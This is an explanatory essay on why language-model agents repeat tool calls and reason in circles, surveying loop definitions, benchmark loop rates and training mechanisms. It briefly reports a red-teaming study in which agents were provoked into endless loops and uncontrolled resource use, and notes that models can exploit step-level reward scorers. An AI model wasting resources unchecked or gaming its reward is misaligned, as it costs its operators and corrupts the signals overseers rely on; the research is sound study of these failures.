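# Repeated queries and circular reasoning in language-model agents, and why outcome rewards miss them

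## How a language agent works and what counts as a wasted step

A language-model agent is a language model connected to something it can act on, such as a file system, a web browser, a database or a simulated house. The model writes an action, usually a call to a tool with some arguments. Software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the longer input and writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train such systems, reports runs of 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

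Some of those turns are wasted, as when an agent makes a call whose answer it already has, returns to a state it has left, or reasons its way to the same conclusion again. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from CodeGym, which turns static coding problems into tasks that a model solves through tool calls. The task was to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server from row 3, column 0, and got back the coordinates 3,0. After some useful work, it ran the identical search twice more and got 3,0 both times. The answer could not change until the agent marked that server as visited, which it did later in the run.

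That case is clear-cut. Plenty of others aren't, since a good agent also checks things twice, and studies draw the line in different places.

### Steps, runs and rewards

A *step* is one action and the observation it returns, such as a file's text, a search result or an error message. A *run* is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task; papers also call it a trajectory, a rollout or an episode. Experiments usually set a *step budget*, the maximum number of steps a run may take.

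Step counts from different papers aren't directly comparable, because papers use different units and different caps, even within one benchmark. For ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts successes within 30 actions but measures costs under a 50-step limit. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their logs, uses a window of 60. Chen and colleagues allow 30 rounds, where a round is one turn of the model and a step is one executed action. One of their untrained agents averaged 16.34 rounds but 15.00 steps per task, so some turns produced no executed action.

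The *state* of an environment is the full set of facts about it at one moment. An agent seldom sees all of it, and researchers call such a setting partially observable. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an agent looking for a laptop has ruled out the dresser but not the bed, the drawer or the shelf. The agent has to act on a *belief*, a working estimate of the facts it can't observe directly, and the belief can be wrong.

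An agent's *policy* maps the history so far to the next action. In a language agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every action it could write. Developers need a score to adjust those probabilities in training. An *outcome reward* is a single score at the end of a run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *process reward* scores individual steps along the way. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that outcome rewards are simple and scale well but don't measure how the agent reached its result, while process rewards give more detailed guidance but take more work to design and more compute, and a model can exploit the scorer.

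*Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the final result. With an outcome reward, this has to be worked out from one number for the whole run. For agents, Zhang splits credit assignment into two layers, finding which turn mattered and finding which tokens mattered within that turn.

### Four runs in one kitchen

Suppose an agent has to put a mug on a table. The kitchen has four closed cupboards. The mug is in cupboard 3, but the agent can't tell this from its instructions. Looking into a cupboard takes one step, in which the door opens, the agent receives a list of the contents, and the door closes. The agent can reach every cupboard from where it starts, and the table is bare and in plain view. The agent can take at most 20 steps.

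- Run A looks into cupboards 1, 2 and 3, takes the mug, walks to the table and puts the mug down. It succeeds in 6 steps.
- Run B does the same, except that after cupboard 2 it goes back and looks into 1 and 2 in turn, six more looks in all, before it tries cupboard 3. It succeeds in 12 steps.
- Run C looks into cupboards 1, 2 and 4 and then goes round the same three for another 17 looks, until the budget runs out. It fails.
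- Run D looks into cupboards 1, 2 and 4, walks to the table and gives up. It fails in 5 steps.

An outcome reward gives A and B a 1 each, and C and D a 0 each. B's six extra looks are clearly wasted, and so are C's last 17. D repeats nothing but still fails, because it never tries cupboard 3. Its only step that might count as wasted is the walk to the table with empty hands. A low count of repeated steps therefore doesn't prove that the search was good.

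### Repeats and cycles

Chen and colleagues define a repeated step using only the log of a run. The tool call at step *t* is *a*ₜ, and the observation is *o*ₜ. A function κ normalises the call so that extra spaces and argument order make no difference. The pair *x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ) is the step's signature, and step *t* is a *repeat* if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. The observations must match byte for byte, but the two steps can be any distance apart.

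*TIDE* instead treats a run as a path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on through the states of the environment. A *cycle* is a stretch of that path that ends in the state where it began (*s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ with *i* < *j*) and contains no smaller cycle. A single action that leaves the state unchanged also counts as a cycle. *TIDE* doesn't treat every cycle as a fault, because the agent may return to a state and then act differently. A *loop* is a cycle that the agent immediately repeats with the same states and actions, and the *loop ratio* is the number of actions in these loops divided by the total number of actions. Chen and colleagues use "loop" more broadly, for any repeat.

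In the kitchen example, counting repeats gives 0 wasted steps for run A, 6 for B, 17 for C and 0 for D. Most people reading the runs would give the same numbers, except that they would also count D's pointless walk.

Counting cycles doesn't separate useful looks from wasted ones, because every look in all four runs is a cycle. Looking into cupboard 1, for example, leaves the mug, the doors and the agent where they were, so it is a cycle of one action. Run A therefore contains three cycles, which are the three steps that located the mug. A first look gives the agent new information, but the state of the environment doesn't include what the agent knows. The stricter notion of a loop doesn't help either. Run B alternates between two cupboards, so it never repeats the same look immediately and has no loops.

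Whether steps form a cycle depends on what the researcher records as the state. In its text environments, *TIDE* compares states by exact text match. For screenshots, it compares numerical summaries of the images and treats two as the same if their similarity is above 0.999. If the text describes only the kitchen, the verdict above stands. If it also includes the latest observation, a first look into cupboard 1 produces a new text and so doesn't complete a cycle, but a later look does. Run B's alternation then becomes a two-action cycle repeated back to back, which the framework defines as a loop. The table shows both readings and omits D's final step because it only ends the run.

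| Run | Steps | Outcome reward | Repeats | Cycles if the state is the kitchen alone | Cycles if the state text includes the last observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last column agrees with the repeats here only because the kitchen is so simple. An agent that takes the mug out of cupboard 3 and puts it straight back has completed a cycle, since the kitchen is back in an earlier state, but it hasn't made the same call twice. An agent can also repeat a call without completing a cycle. A command that adds a line to a file and prints nothing has the same signature every time, but the file keeps growing, and the repeats may not be wasteful. Both definitions are stand-ins for a *wasted step*, which is harder to compute because it is one that neither changes the task's state usefully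 nor tells the agent anything new.

Exact matching is also narrow. An agent that searches for "mug" and then for "a mug" and gets the same page twice has arguably wasted the second search, yet the two calls differ. Chen and colleagues measured such near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool that either have different arguments but return an identical observation, or have arguments that differ by a small edit. They left these out of the definition because, when the agent had its full history, near-duplicates were more common in the tasks it solved than in the tasks it failed. The odds of failure in tasks with near-duplicates were 0.68 times the odds in tasks without them, compared with 1.62 times for exact repeats. Slightly altered queries may be part of how an agent searches.

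### Going back, going round and going in circles on the page

Backtracking creates a cycle, but it often isn't wasteful. Suppose a coding agent tries a fix, sees the tests fail, restores the old version and tries a different fix. The program has returned to an earlier state, but the agent has ruled out one fix and can use that to choose its next move. The problem starts if the agent tries the first fix again. *TIDE* is designed to distinguish these two cases, though its loop condition covers a repeated cycle only when it immediately follows the first.

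A model can go in circles in its reasoning text as well as in its actions. In the kitchen example, it might write five paragraphs that each conclude, in different words, that the mug must be in cupboard 1 or 2, and then take a single step. The action log would contain that one step and no repeats or cycles.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) examines this in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It groups a model's sentences by meaning and plots the order in which the groups occur. In its worked cases, the model repeats ideas well before it starts to repeat itself word for word, so a check for identical strings would detect the loop late. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that chain-of-thought data includes backtracking and reflection, which are cyclic and make it easier for a model to fall into loops. "Let me check that again"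 can introduce a useful correction or a fourth repetition of the same reasoning, so the phrase alone isn't enough to identify a loop.

### When a second look is worth the step

A repeated query can give an agent new information even when the answer is the same. Suppose an agent starts a long job, checks its status, waits, checks again, and gets "still running" both times. The call and the observation both match, so the second check is a repeat by the exact definition, but the agent still learned something because the job could have finished in the meantime. Similarly, if an agent reruns a test after an edit and it fails with the same message, the agent has evidence that the edit didn't help. Comparing log entries byte for byte can't detect that these repeats were informative.

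He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, deal with it through exemptions. Their benchmark examines how coding agents execute a task, not just whether they finish it, and sorts process defects into 11 types in four categories:

- Context management covers stale material that lingers in the model's input, oversized standing instructions, and information that the agent loads and discards too fast to use.
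- Tool-use efficiency covers the four defects closest to wasted steps: Duplicate Step, Tool Call Chain, Dead Step and Long Chain.
- Workflow architecture covers wrappers that merely pass a request along, and parts of a workflow that share so much context that their boundaries blur.
- Tool-ecosystem consistency covers similar tools with mismatched interfaces, and tools that models have trouble finding and using.

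A Duplicate Step is a tool call highly similar to an earlier one, with no substantive change of state to justify it. A Tool Call Chain is a local pattern of retries or alternation, such as A, B, A, B. Run B in the kitchen would qualify as both. A Dead Step is one whose result affects no later message, tool input, file edit, branch decision or state update. The first look in cupboard 1 is not a Dead Step, because finding no mug there sends the agent on to cupboard 2. A Long Chain, for which run C is the clearest candidate, is a run that keeps growing without consolidating any progress, whatever its exact length.

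The Duplicate Step label exempts three kinds of repetition: validation reruns, such as rerunning tests after an edit; commands whose output varies with time, such as polling a job or reloading a page that may have changed; and intended batch processing. Two annotators reviewed each of 200 cases with the task's context in view, and a third settled disagreements. On Duplicate Step, the two agreed 89 percent of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's κ) of 0.77, the highest of all 11 types. The exemption rate was also the highest, at 8 percent, and He and colleagues report that removing the exemptions produced more false alarms for this defect. So people can tell useful repetition from useless repetition fairly reliably, but a person or model has to read the context, which isn't necessary for a byte comparison.

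*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) states the principle neatly in its instructions to a judge model. It defines a "duplicate-fetch" as a call whose result matches one already in the context, when nobody had asked for a repeat and nothing could have changed in between. Run B's extra looks fit this definition because the agent is alone in the kitchen. If someone else were putting mugs away, the same six looks would count as polling.

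A changed answer isn't necessarily a useful one, though. Chen and colleagues never count a repeated call with a new observation as a loop. They call these "productive repeats", and in their untrained agent with a summarised history they made up about 30 percent of all repeated calls. In runs with the full history, the odds of failure in tasks with productive repeats were 2.00 times the odds in tasks without, a stronger link than for exact repeats. This doesn't show that the rechecks did harm, because harder tasks may call for more rechecking, but it does make "productive" look like a generous label.

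Other studies use a broader definition. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge model marks a call as redundant if it could be deleted or merged into a neighbouring call. This covers repeated calls, irrelevant exploration, further checks of a fact the agent has already established, and several small calls where one precise call would do. The paper's automatic count of repeats compares only tool names and normalised arguments, so it would include a repeated status check even if the check returned something new.

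*ET-Agent* (2026) goes further and counts a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused later, or does not contribute to the final answer. The judge is given the correct answer, so it can judge calls in hindsight. Someone who knows that the mug is in cupboard 3 can remove the looks into cupboards 1 and 2 from run A and still get the mug to the table. The agent didn't know this when it chose those looks, and each of them ruled out a place. Waste has to be judged against the history the agent had at the time, and by that standard run A has no wasted steps.

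## What repetition looks like and how common it is

Researchers noticed early on that language-model agents repeat themselves. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark, found that agents exceeded the step limit mainly because they repeated earlier content. MAST, a 2025 study of why teams of agents fail, lists step repetition among its failure types. Several groups have since measured how often agents repeat themselves, and their figures range from 0 to 97 percent, partly because they tested different models and counted different things.

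### Runs that contain a repeat

Chen and colleagues report a loop rate, the share of runs with at least one exact repeat. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, looped in 29.0 percent of its CodeGym runs when it could read its full history, and in 57.3 percent when it worked from summaries of its earlier steps. The larger Qwen3-32B looped in 38.5 percent of runs with summaries. The looping runs of Qwen3-8B contained 6.5 repeats on average, which is more serious than a single repeat in a long run.

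The same small model looped in other environments too:

| Environment | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGym, with summaries | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| ALFWorld | 55.2% | 37.3% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% | 43.9% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% | 7.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% | 3.5% |

In AppWorld the agent operates simulated apps by writing code, and in ScienceWorld it carries out simulated school science experiments. Outside CodeGym, the loop and success figures use each environment's own measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Environments with high loop rates don't always have low success rates. In ScienceWorld nearly every run loops and almost none succeeds, but Open-AgentRL, another collection of agent tasks, has the second-highest loop rate in the table and the highest success rate.

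Loops were less common in web research, where the untrained model looped in 22.4 percent of runs on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Chen and colleagues report 16.6 unproductive duplicate calls per task rather than the share of runs that looped.

### Repeats as a share of all actions

A run with one repeat and a run with thirty count the same in a loop rate. *TIDE* reports its loop ratio, the share of actions in back-to-back loops, for 17 models in five text environments: BlocksWorld (rearranging stacks of blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes), Sudoku, ALFWorld and WebShop (buying products from a simulated online shop). Here are the loop ratios of seven of the models, in percent.

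| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.4 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 63.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.3 | 36.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4 | 35.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.5 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
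| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In *TIDE*, 18 of the 85 combinations of model and environment have loop ratios above 10 percent, and 31 have ratios below 1 percent. Two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, account for half of those 18. The two DeepSeek and two Gemini models never go above 1 percent. The paper's conclusion that most of the models have remarkably high loop ratios therefore seems too strong.

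The framework's other claim, that larger models in a family loop less, mostly holds. The main exception is FrozenLake, where the ratio rises from 32.0 to 37.7 percent between the two Qwen3 Instruct models and from 5.4 to 9.5 percent between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

*TIDE* also analysed existing logs of agents that operate phones and desktop computers, and some that work from screenshots had much higher loop ratios. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for this work, spent 44.8 percent of its actions in loops on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, and 21.3 percent on OSWorld, a desktop one. A system in which GPT-4o planned and a second model carried out the actions had a ratio of 36.8 percent on OSWorld. A model's ratio can vary widely between benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 1.4 percent on OSWorld but 21.6 percent on WindowsAgentArena, another desktop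 benchmark.

On OSWorld, clicks made up roughly half of the looping actions for four of the five systems. In a typical case, an agent would aim at a button, miss, see an unchanged screen and click the same spot again. *TIDE* attributes this to failures of grounding, the ability to find the right place on the screen for an action the model has already chosen.

### Repeated actions on the web

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compared two web agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini. One chose each action as it went along, and the other wrote a full plan first.

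Actions identical to the one just before made up 21 percent of the step-by-step agent's actions and 19 percent of the planning agent's. Their "Repetitiveness Rate" scores were 79 and 81 percent because the metric subtracts the share of repeated actions from 1. Despite the metric's name, a higher score means less repetition.

Even the corrected figures are uncertain. In the paper's worked example, an agent clicks the same filter twice in six actions. Under the stated definition, only the second click is a repeat, so the share should be 1/6, but the paper counts both clicks and reports 2/6. A language model helped score the real runs, and if it counted pairs the same way, the true shares could be as low as half of those reported. Repeating an action also isn't always wasteful, since scrolling down twice brings up new text. On the other hand, the software stopped any run in which the agent repeated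 an action more than three times on the same observation, so the data exclude the longest streaks.

The planning agent repeated a smaller share of its actions than the step-by-step agent, but probably not a smaller number. Shahnovsky and Dror also say that it produced fewer repeated actions despite its longer runs. The planner averaged 20.2 steps per task, the step-by-step agent 15.0 and people 7.9. That works out to roughly 3.8 repeated actions per task for the planner and 3.2 for the step-by-step agent.

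Some of the repetition began with a failed command. In one case the agent tried to scroll down but wrote the command in a form the software didn't accept, so nothing happened. In other cases a valid command failed for no visible reason. Sometimes retrying worked after one or two attempts, and sometimes the agent kept retrying until the software ended the run. At the second attempt, a sensible retry looks the same in the log as the start of a loop.

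### Stuck without an exact repeat

An agent can also make a different call every time without making progress. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this *belief trapping* in *Beyond Memory*. Their software keeps a written record of what the agent believes and what it still has to find out or do. It flags trapping when, over the last eight updates, open items stay open and the record either shows little progress or keeps returning to an earlier state.

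They tested this on RCA-100, a benchmark of 103 incidents in which the agent must work out which part of a software system failed and how. The detection software found trapping in 74 percent of runs with Kimi-K3 and 53 percent with GLM-5.3, both recent Chinese models. Kimi-K3 still got slightly more diagnoses fully right, 51.5 percent compared with 49.5 percent for GLM-5.3.

In one of these incidents, requests to an inventory service had slowed down. Kimi-K3 had to determine whether the service was waiting for its database or was itself slow to process the requests. It searched the logs repeatedly, but the searches couldn't distinguish between the two explanations, and by step 22 its beliefs had barely changed. It needed a measurement of processor activity instead.

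The usual form of trapping depends on the task. In ALFWorld, agents mostly cycled through earlier states. On RCA-100, 56 percent of the trapping was drift, in which the agent's beliefs keep changing in ways that don't bear on the open question. In a medical diagnosis benchmark, 78 percent of the trapping was static, in which new questions don't change the agent's beliefs. Counting only exact repeats could miss much of this trapping.

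The trapping rates come from agents running inside Luo and colleagues' own software, which also tries to free an agent once it is stuck, so they aren't rates for ordinary agents. The software also relies on the model under test for much of the record-keeping. On diagnosis tasks, it measures progress by how much the model's stated confidence changes, so part of the gap between the two models may come from how readily each one revises its stated confidence.

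Repetition inside a model's written reasoning is harder to count, but training can increase it. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and added a bonus for length to the reward for a correct answer. The answers grew longer. When the researchers compared answers to the same questions from different stages of training, they found that the later growth tended to coincide with more cyclic reasoning, so at least some of the extra text seems to have been repetition.

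The same researchers sampled 64 answers per question from the models before this training. On questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest for answers near the average length of a correct answer and lower for much longer ones. The extra length may not cause the errors, since a model that has already made a mistake may write more.

### Agents that never finish

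Benchmark runs end at a step budget, but agents that people leave running have no such limit. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six of these agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and permission to run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The resulting failures included action loops and uncontrolled resource use, and one of the eleven case studies is titled "Waste of Resources (Looping)".

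In this kind of setting, agents can get into loops that a benchmark would cut short. Two agents in one chat channel can keep answering each other indefinitely, and a search for exact repeats would miss this because each reply is new text. A background process with no stopping condition can keep running long after the conversation that started it. By default, the software in this study also woke each agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so an item that the agent could never complete might come up at every check.

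Shapira and colleagues show that such failures happen, but their results can't be used to estimate how often. Their participants were trying to provoke trouble, and a single example is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

### Looping runs fail more often

Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without a loop for six models, and in all six the runs with a loop failed more often. The failure rate averaged 59.5 percent with a loop and 33.4 percent without one. Qwen3-8B failed 85 percent of its runs with a loop and 68 percent of those without. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, failed 48 percent and 12 percent. All of these agents worked with shortened histories.

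Looping runs were also longer. With Qwen3-8B, they took 10.5 more actions than loop-free runs and added about 11,000 tokens to the transcript. Only 6.5 of those extra actions were repeats. The other four or so were new steps, so looping runs would have been longer even without their repeats.

That suggests task difficulty is involved. A hard task can cause an agent both to loop and to fail, which alone can produce a large gap in failure rates between runs with and without loops. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. It fails 10 percent of the easy ones and 80 percent of the hard ones, whether or not it loops, and it loops in 20 percent of the easy runs and 80 percent of the hard runs. The looping runs are then 10 easy and 40 hard ones, of which 33 fail. The loop-free runs are 40 easy and 10 hard ones, of which 12 fail. The failure rates are 66 and 24 percent, even though looping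 caused none of the failures.

Longer runs are more likely to contain repeats. If every step had a 2 percent chance of being a repeat, 18 percent of 10-step runs would contain at least one, compared with 64 percent of 50-step runs. An agent that can't solve a task tends to keep going, so it has more opportunities to loop.

On OSWorld, *TIDE* scored screenshot agents from 0 to 100 based on how many tasks they solved and how early. UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored 26.3 on runs without loops and 5.3 on runs with them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.0 and 6.9. *TIDE* calls a low loop ratio a necessary condition for good performance, but its FrozenLake results don't fit that claim very well. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 61 percent of the tasks with a loop ratio of 37.7 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 12 percent with a loop ratio of 5.4 percent.

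Under a fixed step budget, every repeat leaves one fewer step for useful work, so loops are still likely to do some harm. A more convincing test is to remove the loops and see whether success rises. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B out of most of its loops, its success rate barely changed, while two larger Qwen3 models gained about 7 percentage points. Loops probably cause some failures, but the raw gap between looping and loop-free runs likely overstates how many.

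### Why the rates can't be ranked

Suppose an agent behaved on every task as it did in run B of the kitchen example, going back and forth between two cupboards. Its loop rate would be 100 percent, because every run contains a repeat. Half of its steps (6 of 12) would be repeats. By Shahnovsky and Dror's definition, it would have no repetition, because no action is identical to the one just before it. Its loop ratio in *TIDE* would also be 0 if the state covers only the kitchen.

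Published figures differ in the same way. On ALFWorld, 11 of the 17 models in *TIDE* have loop ratios below 1 percent, while Chen and colleagues report a loop rate of 55.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. Both results can be true, because an agent can repeat itself somewhere in most of its runs and still spend very few actions in back-to-back loops. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly.

The set-ups also differ. The WebArena agents had at most 30 steps and used a setting that makes the model's choices more random. Luo and colleagues allowed up to 150 tool calls on RCA-100 and set the randomness to zero. Readers can reasonably compare percentages within one study, where the models face the same tasks under the same rules. A higher percentage in one study than in another is very weak evidence that its agents waste more steps.

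None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had near-zero ratios, but on fairly short text tasks and under a narrow definition of a loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models that Chen and colleagues ran with a full history, but its loop rate rose 2.9-fold when the software shortened that history. My best reading is that stronger models seldom make the same move twice in a row but can still lose track over longer tasks.

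Independent tests don't always show how a particular model compares with others. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on agent tests by government bodies from Singapore, Britain, Japan and elsewhere. The tests mainly aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information identifies the two agents only as Model A ("larger, closed-weights") and Model B ("smaller, open-weights").

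## Why a language model tends to choose the same action again

A language model writes text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far, and the software picks one. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the most probable token. For an agent, the text so far includes its own earlier actions, and an earlier action can make the same action more probable the next time. An action can also be the most probable one from the start and remain so because the new input doesn't change the ranking. Most of the careful work on both effects uses ordinary text, mathematical reasoning or artificial puzzles, and there is less evidence from agents that use tools.

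### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Researchers studied repetition in language models well before agents were common. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and let it continue passages by greedy decoding. In one example, the model wrote that a lunar crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence. Immediate whole-sentence repeats are rare in the human-written articles, at about 0.02 percent.

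Researchers measured how repetition affects a language model's predictions by pasting a sentence into its input many times and recording the probability of each token in every copy. For example, the model usually gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens. With more copies, the average probability rose almost steadily until it levelled off. Even strings of random words showed this self-reinforcement, but it was stronger for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output.

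Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy earlier text as a shortcut. Copying is often correct because names and set phrases recur in long documents, but the model overapplies it to whole sentences.

Much newer models show a similar pattern in their reasoning text. *Circular Reasoning* tests them on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen because they provoke loops, such as computing a square root to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, looped on 62.0 percent of the problems. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3 percent. Every kind of model produced some loops that were endless strings of digits. Loops of repeated statements were common in several reasoning models and rare in models without reasoning training.

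In the two open models whose internals were examined, the probability of the top token jumps when a loop begins, and the alternatives nearly vanish. The model's activations at the same word also become almost identical from one round to the next. Part of the reason may be *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. These weights concentrate on the first few tokens of the input and on the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of repeats, they dominate the prediction, and the model writes another one.

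Loops in which the model repeated statements often started when it could neither solve the problem nor give up. Just before the repetition began, words like "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and the model gave them more of its attention. These are correlations, so they don't establish that attention to such words causes the loop. Self-reinforcement also explains why a model stays in a loop better than it explains why the model entered one.

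### When the right step is hard to learn

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* traces the start of loops to errors in what a model learned. Suppose a model learns from examples in which a more capable "teacher" either makes progress or does something easy that leads back to the same decision, such as restating a known fact. Proposition 3.1 covers the case where the model can't learn which progress-making step fits which situation.

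The set-up has *n* types of situation, all equally common. Each type has its own correct "hard" action, and one "easy" action is available in all of them. The teacher takes the easy action with probability *p* and the correct hard action with probability 1 − *p*. The learner can't tell the types apart, so it must use the same probabilities everywhere. According to the proposition, the best fit to the training data gives the easy action probability *p* and each hard action probability (1 − *p*)/*n*.

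Take *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5. As an illustration, imagine a coding agent whose teacher reruns the failing test 30 percent of the time and otherwise makes the correct edit, which is one of five possible edits depending on the bug. If *q*₀ is the learner's probability for rerunning the test and *q*₁ to *q*₅ are its probabilities for the edits, training minimises the average loss

−0.3 log *q*₀ − 0.7 × (log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + log *q*₃ + log *q*₄ + log *q*₅)/5,

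where the six probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is at *q*₀ = 0.3, with 0.14 for each edit. These are simply the frequencies in the training data once the learner ignores which bug it is looking at.

The teacher makes the correct edit more than twice as often as it reruns the test. But the learner's most probable action is the rerun, at 0.30, because the remaining 0.70 is split among five possible edits at 0.14 each. Greedy decoding therefore picks the rerun, the test fails again, and the agent returns to the same decision and picks the rerun again. The rerun is the most probable action whenever there are three or more possible edits; with only two, each would get 0.35 and the agent would try one.

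The paper calls this risk aversion, though the learner doesn't evaluate risk. It fits the data as closely as it can, and greedy decoding then picks the most likely action every time, even when that action's probability is only 30 percent.

The researchers tested the idea by training small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a route-finding puzzle. Each puzzle is a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a hub with five branches of four steps each, and the goal is at the end of one branch. In the training examples, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the choice of branch at the hub.

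Under greedy decoding, the trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.48 percent of puzzles, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20 percent. When the researchers shortened the branches to two steps, the model learned to pick the right one and the loops essentially disappeared. The easy way back was still there, so this is convincing evidence that the difficulty of learning the right branch caused the loops in this puzzle.

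In the same puzzle, self-reinforcement can come from training data. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the probability of jumping back normally stayed roughly constant across visits to the hub. When the researchers replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only bounced between the start and the hub, that probability rose towards 1 as a loop went on. A tiny amount of repetitive training text may therefore be enough to make a loop very hard to leave, though some other error has to start it.

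### Small errors that persist

A model can also loop when every move is easy to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk follows a random branch to its end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2, but the trained model gave some slightly more and others slightly less.

These errors were *temporally correlated*, meaning the same branches stayed slightly ahead from one visit to the next. They would have done little harm if they had changed between visits. The model's top prediction was the same on consecutive visits 80.46 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the top prediction, however small its lead, so the model kept going down branches it had already found to be dead ends. On average, it visited its most-used branch 11.84 times per puzzle, and it reached the goal in only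 44.43 percent of the puzzles.

At least part of this persistence occurred without any earlier choice for the model to copy. The model can see which branch it took last time and could be copying it, but its second most probable prediction also stayed the same 60.29 percent of the time, even though greedy decoding never selects that prediction.

The researchers removed these loops by changing the training walks. After a walk had tried a branch, the probability of choosing that branch again dropped by 0.1, and the untried branches shared the difference. A model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle. In the kitchen example, the demonstrations would show a searcher who slightly favours unopened cupboards.

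### Reasoning models on mathematics problems

Real reasoning models have no labelled branches to count, so *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tests the theory's predictions on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. A response counts as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or word fragments appears at least 20 times. This criterion is strict, and looser versions mostly caught harmless reuse of a formula.

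Under greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of one model family looped in 76 percent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on responses from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the gap is good evidence that imperfect learning is involved, though it doesn't show which kind of error is responsible.

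How often a model loops also depends on the difficulty of the problem. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest third. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly announced that they were about to present it, which happens more on problems they can solve. A small amount of reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the Phi-4 models looped, although such training can narrow a model's choices in other ways.

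Two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses resemble the two mechanisms. In one, the model had to find the probability that a certain two-letter word contains the letter G, but it kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the response off just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher, at a moderate temperature. A key insight appeared in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

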